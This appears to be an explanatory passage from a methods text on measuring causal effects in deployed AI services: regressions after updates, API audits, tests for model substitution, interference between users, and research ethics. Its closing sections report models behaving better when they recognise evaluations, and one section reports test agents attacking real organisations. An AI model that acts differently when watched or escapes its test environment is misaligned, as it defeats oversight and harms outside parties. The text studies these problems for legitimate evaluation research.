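A service can also get worse with no change to either weights or instructions. In August 2025, Claude's users began to complain about its answers, and many assume in such cases that the provider has swapped the model for a cheaper one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the software and hardware that ran the models:

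| Fault | Began | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 | Began deploying a fix on September 4 |
| Errors on one type of chip put stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious coding mistakes, into answers | August 25 | Rolled back the change on September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token | August 25 or 26 | Rolled back the change between September 4 and 12, model by model |

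The first fault initially misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that misrouting made a request 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The average success rate would fall by 0.16 points. With success rates near 50%, an analyst would need about 780,000 requests from before the fault began and as many from after for that drop to be twice its standard error. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers caused more of them to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% were. At that rate, the average would drop by 3.2 points, and about 2,000 requests from each period would be enough.

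That change was a natural experiment, since Anthropic made it for reasons unrelated to the quality of answers. Complaints jumped on the same day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change because it considered the change routine. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server usually had the next ones sent there too. Some users saw a badly degraded model while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

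Comparisons across platforms were more informative, because the weights alone can't explain a decline that appears on one platform but not on another that serves the same weights. Customers could also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The second and third faults did not affect those services, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

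The compiler bug shows how hard it can be to name a single cause. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. The following August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, which the workaround had been hiding. The bad answers occurred only because the bug was present and the workaround was gone, so either fixing the bug or restoring the workaround would have stopped them.

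Anthropic could reproduce this fault on a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but not on Sonnet 4. It rolled back the code on Sonnet 4 anyway as a precaution, so that rollback is not evidence that the fault had affected the model. As with Grok, all of this comes from the company. Anthropic's account is more detailed than xAI's, and customers can compare its dates and shares of traffic with their own records, but outsiders can't verify that the weights stayed the same.

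### Interrupted time series

An outsider who can't run the old version has to estimate what would have happened without the update. In an interrupted time series, the analyst does this from the outcome's own history. She measures the outcome at regular intervals before and after a known date, fits a line to the earlier measurements, and extends it past the date. The gap between this line and what happened is the estimated effect. As a single equation,

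*Y* = *α* + *βt* + *γS* + *δS*(*t* − *t*₀) + error,

where *Y* is the outcome, *t* is time, *t*₀ is the date of the update, and *S* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The coefficient *β* is the trend before the update, *γ* is the immediate jump and *δ* is the change in the trend.

Suppose that flattery appeared in 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% of a model's answers in the four weeks before an update, and in 20% in the week after. The rate was already rising by one point a week and would have reached 13% without the update, so the update's estimated effect is 7 points. Subtracting the rate in the last week before the update from the rate in the first week after gives 8 points because it ignores the trend.

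This works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else relevant happened at the same time. Both conditions are hard to meet in a service that changes constantly. In *Causal Software Engineering*, Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) give the example of engineers who release a new rule for retrying failed requests and see delays fall within the hour. In that same hour, another part of the system also gets more servers, and traffic moves away from a busy region. When the engineers repeat the release without those changes, delays return. Pietrantuono and colleagues propose that teams keep an intervention log, which records each change and everything else that changed at the time.

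Claude Code's users lacked such a log in the spring of 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analyzed records of her own use and found that the program had become much worse at complex work. TechRadar reported that lapses such as asking for unnecessary permission had risen from zero in early March to about 10 a day. She found that the decline correlated strongly with a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users.

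Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that this change affected only the display. It also meant that saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. An interrupted time series can't detect by itself that, in that case, the measurement had changed along with the service. Cherny pointed to two other changes. On February 9, the new Opus 4.6 model had begun adjusting the length of its own reasoning, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort level. Only the first could explain Laurenzo's finding that reasoning had already become much shorter by late February.

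Users could have known about the effort setting. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had listed it in its public record of changes, according to Fortune (2026), and the program itself displayed a notice. The next problem was one that Anthropic didn't know about either. Anthropic's investigation eventually found three causes of the complaints, including the line about length:

| Change to Claude Code | In force, 2026 |
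|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 |
| Line in the system prompt limiting length | April 16 to 20 |

To people using the program, the three changes looked like one long, uneven decline. Their staggered dates help to separate them. Only the lower effort was in force until March 25, and only the bug was from April 8 until its repair on April 10. None of the three was in force between that repair and April 16, so those days can serve as a baseline. An analyst with daily scores for Opus 4.6 on a fixed set of tasks could estimate the effect of each change. She would need to leave out any series of scores that switches to Opus 4.7 partway through, because that model came out on the same day as the line about length.

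Even then, the windows are short. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a benchmark that ran every task without a break would not have triggered it.

### A snapshot as control

Some providers update the default model but let customers keep using a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says it will not change. The snapshot can show the effects of other events around the date of the update. In a method called difference-in-differences, the analyst subtracts the change in the snapshot's measured behavior from the change in the default model's over the same period.

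| Share of answers with flattery | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Snapshot | 11% | 13% | 2 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 7 points | **6 points** |

Flattery may have risen in the unchanged model because exams had just ended and more students were sharing essays they were proud of. Or the analyst may use another model to label flattery, and that model became more likely to label a response as flattery. Either would affect both rows, so subtracting one row's change from the other's removes it. This also removes the lasting difference of 1 point between the two models. The interrupted time series gave 7 points for the same default model because its old trend predicted a rise of only 1.

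The method assumes that, without the update, both models' rates would have changed by the same amount. The default model's rate would then have gone from 12% to 14%, and the remaining 6 points are the effect of the update. Nobody can observe that 14%, but the analyst can check whether the two rates rose and fell together in earlier weeks. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven.

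The assumption would fail if different people use the two models. Businesses often stay on a snapshot to keep their software working, while the public uses the default model. If students use only the default, the end of exams raises flattery there and not in the snapshot, and an analyst would mistake the rise for an effect of the update. She can prevent this by sending the same fixed prompts to both models on the same days, but the result then applies only to those prompts, not to the requests that users send. The assumption also depends on the scale. If, without the update, both rates would have risen by the same proportion rather than the same number of points, the default would have reached 14.2%, and the estimated effect would be 5.8 points.

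With 1,000 answers behind each of the four percentages, the standard error of the estimate is

√((0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.11 × 0.89 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 1,000) ≈ 2.2 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 10.3. This covers only the error from sampling answers. If the gap between the two models often moved by 3 or 4 points from week to week before the update, a change of 6 is less remarkable than the interval suggests, and collecting more answers in the same two weeks won't help.

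The estimate also leaves out any effect shared by both models, even if it comes from the update itself. If the provider moved both models to new servers at the same time, the method would miss any effect of the servers. It also relies on the provider's claim that the snapshot is fixed, and detecting unannounced changes is a separate problem for outsiders.

The control can be a snapshot or a deployment that the change didn't affect. Anthropic says that the three changes to Claude Code didn't affect its API, so a programmer who ran the same tasks through both could have subtracted the change in the API's results from the change in Claude Code's. For the 2025 faults on Anthropic's own servers, Sonnet 4 on Google's cloud could have been the control.

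### A lost ability or a changed habit?

An estimated effect, however accurate, applies only to what the analyst measured. An early dispute over GPT-4 was about this limit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of the model. They could send both snapshots the same questions, so they didn't need to estimate a trend. But only OpenAI knew what had changed between the two, so any difference they found was again the combined effect of all the changes.

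One task in the first version of the paper was to say whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers tested were prime. A Fortune headline (Confino 2023) said ChatGPT had gone from 98% correct to 2%, and many users took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. Because the original test used only primes, this change in guessing looked like a collapse in ability. They argued that neither version was really checking for divisors, so the March version had never had the ability that the June version seemed to have lost.

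Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. Their published breakdown of GPT-4's answers gives these scores:

| GPT-4 | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version called nearly everything composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March version did much better on composites here than in their test. This is probably because they had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, half or more of which are even or end in 5. The March version could evidently spot easy cases, so it was doing more than guessing, even if it couldn't carry out the full procedure.

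The June version may still have that modest ability and have only stopped writing out its steps. Both versions received a prompt to think step by step. GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March and 4 in June, just enough for "[No]". Without the request to think step by step, the March version got only 59.6% right, so most of its advantage came from writing out steps, which the June version no longer did when asked. A better prompt should restore a lost habit but not a lost ability. A fair test would find wording that gets the June version to write out the steps and then compare its accuracy with March's.

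Chen and colleagues compared code written by the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of programs that ran without editing and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the testing site couldn't process. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed on 70% of the problems, compared with 52% in March. That is a gain of nine problems out of 50, some of which may be due to chance. A company that ran the answers unedited in its own software would still have seen most of the previously working programs fail.

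## What prevents a clean experiment on a deployed model?

Outsiders who compare a model before and after an update have to work with whatever the provider changed. An experimenter who wants to choose the change herself needs access to the right part of the system. The rest of the system must also stay the same while she measures, users' outcomes must not depend on one another, and she must be able to run the test without hurting anyone.

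### Getting access

| Access | What she can change | What she can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any activation, weight or instruction | The provider's own instructions, routing and users |
| API | Prompts, often the temperature and system prompt, sometimes the snapshot | Activations, serving software, the public's reactions |
| Public interface only | Her own messages and account settings | All of the above, and usually the system prompt and the choice of model |

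Running a model's weights on her own machines gives a researcher the most control, but it leaves out the rest of the deployed system. The public interface includes everything an ordinary user meets, but she can vary very little of it. An API lies in between, and how much she can learn from it depends on what the provider returns. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model, and log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens.

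European law is starting to give outsiders more data. On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. Vetted researchers can then request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors. Researchers without vetting will have a right to any data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

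Nobody has decided how much of ChatGPT these rights cover. The designation rests on its search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system". Applicants also have to specify the data they want and show that the request is necessary and proportionate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. That is difficult for someone who doesn't know what records a company keeps.

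These rights cover only data, which is their main limit for causal questions. A researcher can't use them to make OpenAI assign users at random, and she still can't tell from more logs whether length or difficulty raises approval. The most useful records to request may be from A/B tests OpenAI has already run, because OpenAI will have assigned users at random in those tests.

The Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office began by sending written questions to providers in late August (August 24 according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but August 29 according to Mondaq, *The European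 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some of the questions were about outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself, which could include the kind of experiment that academics can't run.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could compare two sets of weights under the same system prompt, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the evaluator can choose the comparisons and publish the results. In November, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act already requires makers of very capable models to use external experts.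 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the AI Office was still analyzing the companies' answers about how they use such experts.

### Keeping the model the same

Identical requests to a deployed model may get different answers even with random sampling turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

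A deployed model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

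If the experimenter mixes treated and untreated requests in random order, variation in batch size only adds noise. If she sends all the untreated ones at night and all the treated ones at midday, server load becomes a confounder. Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes the problem at its source. With it, He and colleagues got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test, their best version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26, though they had not tried hard to make it fast.

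Caching can hide some or all of an effect. Some services store answers and reuse them for similar requests. In the audit of job applications, suppose the true gap between two names is 2 percentage points, but 30% of the applications with the second name receive the stored decision for the first. The auditor would measure a gap of only 1.4 points. She can check for a simple cache by sending one prompt repeatedly at a high temperature. Long answers should rarely match word for word at that setting, so repeated matches suggest a cache.

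Routing causes a different error, because the treatment may change which model answers. Suppose a service's large model is right 90% of the time and its small one 70%, and that adding "think carefully" to a question raises the share sent to the large model from 20% to 60%. Accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, even if the phrase makes neither model more accurate. The 8 points are a real effect of the phrase on this service, but a customer who always uses the large model will gain nothing from it. Choosing a fixed model through the API, where the provider allows it, separates the phrase's effect on routing from its effect on a model's accuracy.

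Finally, the provider may change the model during the experiment without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token. They compared each day's average with the next day's and reported a change only if the shift was large and far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

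They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, if changes arrive at random, a three-month study of one endpoint has a 19% chance (1 − *e*^(−0.215)) of encountering at least one change. The risk varies by provider, since OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, but these also made up roughly four-fifths of the endpoints.

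Nobody has confirmed these changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers, said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so an experimenter can run it alongside her own study and look more closely when it signals a change. But it needs log probabilities, and in September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

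In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without using log probabilities. They search for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. A slight change to the weights can break such a tie, so at a low temperature the visible answers change noticeably. They report that this method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones and detects changes about as well as the best methods that use log probabilities.

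### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the question of whether a model has changed into a comparison of two samples. One sample comes from a reference, such as weights that the developer has published or the same service a month earlier. The other comes from the service as it is now. The hypothesis under test is that both give every possible answer to the chosen prompts with the same probability. The test has four steps:

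1. Collect several answers to each prompt from both sources.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the reference sample to the average for pairs within the service's sample, and subtract twice the average for pairs that take one answer from each.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and repeat step 3. If the original result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

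The quantity in step 3 estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the service 60% of the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if the service also returned "yes" 90% of the time. As in the audit of job applications, a comparison at temperature zero would miss the difference between 90% and 60%.

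Counting matches position by position makes the test efficient, but the test can miss differences between sources. Suppose one source answers "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and the other answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. Two answers from the same source match in one position on average, as do two answers from different sources. The distance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although the sources never give the same answer.

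In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected real differences with a median power of 77.4%. The differences included quantization, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common lower-precision version, and 11 met that standard.

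One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model would have been. That doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers were less varied than the reference's, and a service that handled the temperature setting wrongly could produce the same pattern. (All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

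A pass is weak evidence when the test has little statistical power. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a provider serves the model faithfully. A provider may also try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute another model on only some requests, or that treat benchmark questions differently from other requests.

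*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that works better when a service only occasionally substitutes another model. The auditor runs the model the service claims to use many times on each prompt, scores all the answers, and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service is using the same model, every rank is equally likely.

An honest provider may apply its own temperature, system prompt or penalty on repeated words without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, finds that when the two tests allowed for such settings, neither could detect a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. This result comes from the designers of a rival test, who adapted the earlier methods for the comparison.

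Their own method distinguishes substitution from honest changes in settings. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat less likely under the claimed model, while a substitute makes a few answers very unlikely. The method therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole set and counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 apparently honest endpoints. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never detected the substitution.

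This method and the rank test need the claimed model's weights, so they can't check Claude or GPT this way. A customer of a closed model can still use the test by Gao and colleagues to compare the service with itself before, during and after an experiment. If the test finds a difference, she can analyze the periods before and after the change as separate regimes.

### Users who affect one another

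The difference in outcomes between two randomly chosen groups of users normally shows what would happen if everyone moved from one condition to the other. This fails when there is interference, meaning that one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. Suppose an operator gives half her users longer answers, which raises their approval by 3 points but also slows down the servers for everyone. The delay lowers every user's approval by 2.5 points when half the users get longer answers, and by 5 points when all of them do. The experiment would show a gain of 3 points, but giving everyone longer answers would lower approval by 2 points.

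| | Short answers | Long answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of users get each | −2.5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Everyone gets the same | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The experiment favors a change that would make users less happy. The operator can avoid this by assigning whole servers at random, each with its own users, so that every server gives only long or only short answers. But users on one server are affected by the same changes in its performance, so they provide less information than the same number of independent users. If 10,000 users are spread evenly over 20 servers and the correlation between users of the same server is 0.01, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The experiment is then as precise as one with about 1,700 independent users.

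The two groups can also affect each other through training. Suppose the assistant asks clarifying questions in half of its conversations. The questions don't change approval in the conversation itself, but they produce better training data. The developer trains one model on the ratings from both groups and serves it to both. If training only on conversations with questions would raise approval by 6 points, and training on an equal mixture raises it by 3, both groups gain 3 and the experiment shows no difference. To see the effect, the developer has to train a separate model for each group on that group's data alone, and each model then has half as much data to learn from. (Research on performative prediction studies the same loop without the two groups.)

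Sometimes an algorithm undoes the randomization. The marketing researchers Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz describe this problem in advertising tests and call it divergent delivery. The platform randomly divides users into two groups, one for each ad. Within each group, its delivery algorithm then shows the ad to the people predicted to respond. Different ads attract different people, so the two audiences may no longer be comparable.

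For example, suppose office workers click on 4% of ads for an assistant and students on 2%, whatever the ad says. The algorithm shows an ad about saving time to an audience that is 80% workers, and one about learning to an audience that is 30% workers. The first gets clicks from 3.6% of its viewers and the second from 2.6%, although the wording made no difference. An advertiser who plans to keep using the same algorithm may only care which combination of ad and audience does better. But measuring how people respond to the wording requires showing both ads to the same mix of people. The problem will also arise inside chat services, since OpenAI has announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note.

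A platform can also change what the control group receives. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved some consenting Facebook users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers detected no effect on political polarization.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had changed the algorithmic feed during the study by introducing emergency measures after the election to limit misinformation. Because the control group received this altered feed for part of the study, readers might conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation when the study didn't test that algorithm alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that untrustworthy sources supply 10% of the usual feed, 7% of the emergency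 feed and 9% of the chronological feed. Switching to chronological order would then raise their share by 2 percentage points relative to the emergency feed but lower it by 1 point relative to the usual feed.

The original authors defended their results as a valid comparison of the two feeds during the study period. Both sides can be right, because randomization makes the two groups comparable but doesn't make the control group representative of other times. With a log of Meta's interventions, the researchers could have estimated the effect separately before and after the emergency measures.

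### Harm and consent

Some experiments would work technically but expose people to risks they haven't accepted. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, without telling its users. Some accounts claimed personal histories, such as being a rape survivor, and some replies used guesses about the other person's age, gender and politics. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish.

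Their draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. Even apart from the ethics, that comparison is weaker than it sounds because human commenters chose which posts to answer. The researchers assigned posts at random to different versions of the AI, so only the comparison among those versions was randomized.

Telling each user which comments came from an AI would have changed the reactions the researchers wanted to measure. They could instead have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to read some AI comments without knowing which, and told them afterward. Volunteers may be harder or easier to persuade than other users, so the estimate might not apply to the whole forum. This could have weakened the study, but the secret design put the burden on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

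Evaluations of AI agents can harm people and organizations that never agreed to take part. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, and it then temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Such evaluations are meant to measure what a model does inside a closed environment, so when the environment isn't closed, the results no longer describe the planned experiment.

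The full extent of such incidents is unclear. The Commission learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen told reporters that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO. In November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models still being tested. A Commission official answered that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports.

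The safest remedy is to give the model copies of outside services and no connection to the real ones, have someone other than the test's designers check this setup, and stop the run at the first sign of outside contact. But every copied service makes the test less like ordinary use and gives the model another way to recognize that it is in a test.

### Staged releases and safer interventions

An operator can learn about a change while limiting the harm by releasing it in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%. Each stage is an experiment if she chooses the users at random, but if she starts with volunteers, she is partly comparing enthusiasts with everyone else. Pietrantuono and colleagues propose that teams set a limit on harm in advance and expand a release only if the upper bound on the estimated harm stays below that limit. The proposal is a plan for future tools, and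 they haven't measured how well it works.

Suppose 1% of answers contain a serious error, and the operator will accept an increase of at most 0.2 percentage points. At each stage, she compares equal numbers of answers from the old and new versions.

| Answers per version | Error rates | Estimated increase | Upper 95% bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00% and 1.05% | 0.05 points | 0.28 points | Stay at this stage |
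| 40,000 | 1.00% and 1.05% | 0.05 points | 0.17 points | Expand |

The estimate is the same in both rows, but only the larger sample rules out an unacceptable increase. If she checks the numbers every day, she needs a wider interval, as with activation patching. The rule also protects only against harms she measures, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o didn't measure flattery. Small stages can miss interference too, since 1% of users can't slow the servers much.

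She can also choose each intervention for what it will teach her. If her assistant's answers are always between 200 and 400 words long, for instance, her logs hold no direct evidence about 800. Hammar and Stadler (2025), in *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning*, developed a method that chooses temporary changes to a computer system, such as a lower limit on a service's processing power. It looks for the sequence of changes that minimizes the sum, over time, of

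error in the causal model + cost of the intervention,

with later periods counting for less. After each change, the method waits for the system to settle, takes measurements, restores the old setting and updates its estimates of how uncertain each part of the model is. Doing nothing is always one of the options. On a test system with two web services, Hammar and Stadler found that this gave accurate predictions of response times with little disruption.

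An operator who wanted to know the effect of 800-word answers could similarly try 500-word answers in a few conversations first, and go further only if the results left her uncertain and nothing had gone wrong. But Hammar and Stadler assume that the experimenter already knows which variables affect which, as engineers often do for a web service, and only has to learn how strongly. For a chat assistant, the direction of an effect may itself be in dispute. The method also requires an estimate of the harm from every intervention before anyone tries it. An operator can estimate the harm from slower replies, but not from an accident she hasn't imagined, so she also needs fixed limits on what the model can reach during a test.

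## Do test results carry over to deployment if the model can tell the difference?

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a perfectly randomized experiment can mislead an operator about ordinary use.

Let *x* be the change under study, *Y* misbehavior and *S* the setting. The experiment estimates p(*Y* | do(*x*), *S* = test), but the operator wants to know p(*Y* | do(*x*), *S* = use). Randomizing *x* protects the estimate from confounders within the test. To apply the result to the deployed system, the operator also needs an assumption about how the two settings differ.

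Suppose a model recognizes 60% of its tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes and 6% of the rest. The measured misbehavior rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 6% of similar situations, twice the measured rate.

The estimated effect of a change can be wrong too. Suppose a round of safety training only increases the share of tests the model recognizes, from 20% to 60%. The measured rate falls from 5% to 3%, so the experiment correctly measures an improvement of 2 percentage points in tests, but the rate in ordinary use stays at 6%.

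The figure of 6% assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempting a scenario is. Without that assumption, the same test results fit very different rates:

| The scenarios that the model recognized were | Misbehavior in them without recognition | Misbehavior in all tests without recognition |
|---|---|---|
| As tempting as the others | 6% | 6% |
| More tempting | 10% | 8.4% |
| Too implausible to tempt it | 1% | 3% |

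In the last row, recognizing a test doesn't change the model's behavior. Telling the rows apart requires changing whether the model recognizes a test while keeping the scenario the same. Even then, the result applies only to real situations as tempting as the tests, and most conversations are much less tempting.

### How often do models recognize tests?

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked frontier models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from deployment. The models did well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 the same question about full records of its own earlier work. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test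 as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions.

A model that answers correctly when asked may not have noticed anything while it was doing the task. Many evaluators therefore count how often a model mentions a test unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used both measures on Claude models:

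| Models compared | Recognizes tests when asked | Mentions a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | About the same | 3.5%, then 16.6% |
| Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 12.5%, then 45.5% | 11.0%, then 2.3% |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the Sonnet figures, and Donnelly and colleagues report the Opus figures. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although it was much better at recognizing them, so a low rate of mentions is not evidence that a model can't recognize tests.

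Training seems to make models more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that this awareness emerged in Sonnet 4.5 during the later stages of training. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, and found that the model mentioned tests much more often after reinforcement learning than after the earlier stages of training. They suggest that a model may learn to anticipate what its evaluators will reward.

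Anthropic suspects a more specific cause in Sonnet 4.5, whose safety training may have come to include behaviors similar to those in its tests. If so, the model had adapted to the policy the tests were part of, and the tests lost some of their value for the reason Lucas gave.

Some evaluators have stopped relying on such tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, including one about blackmail, because the model often said it was being tested. Willison quotes the company as saying that it doesn't trust those results to represent behavior in real situations of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

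### Why is a correlation with good conduct not enough?

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that evaluates how models behave, tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and found strategic deception in none of its tasks, compared with up to 12% for other models. But Sonnet 4.5 also referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, versus 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, it was more honest in runs where its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. Apollo said it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the lack of deception. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a similar finding by the company Goodfire and AISI that stated awareness inflates the measured safety of newer open models.

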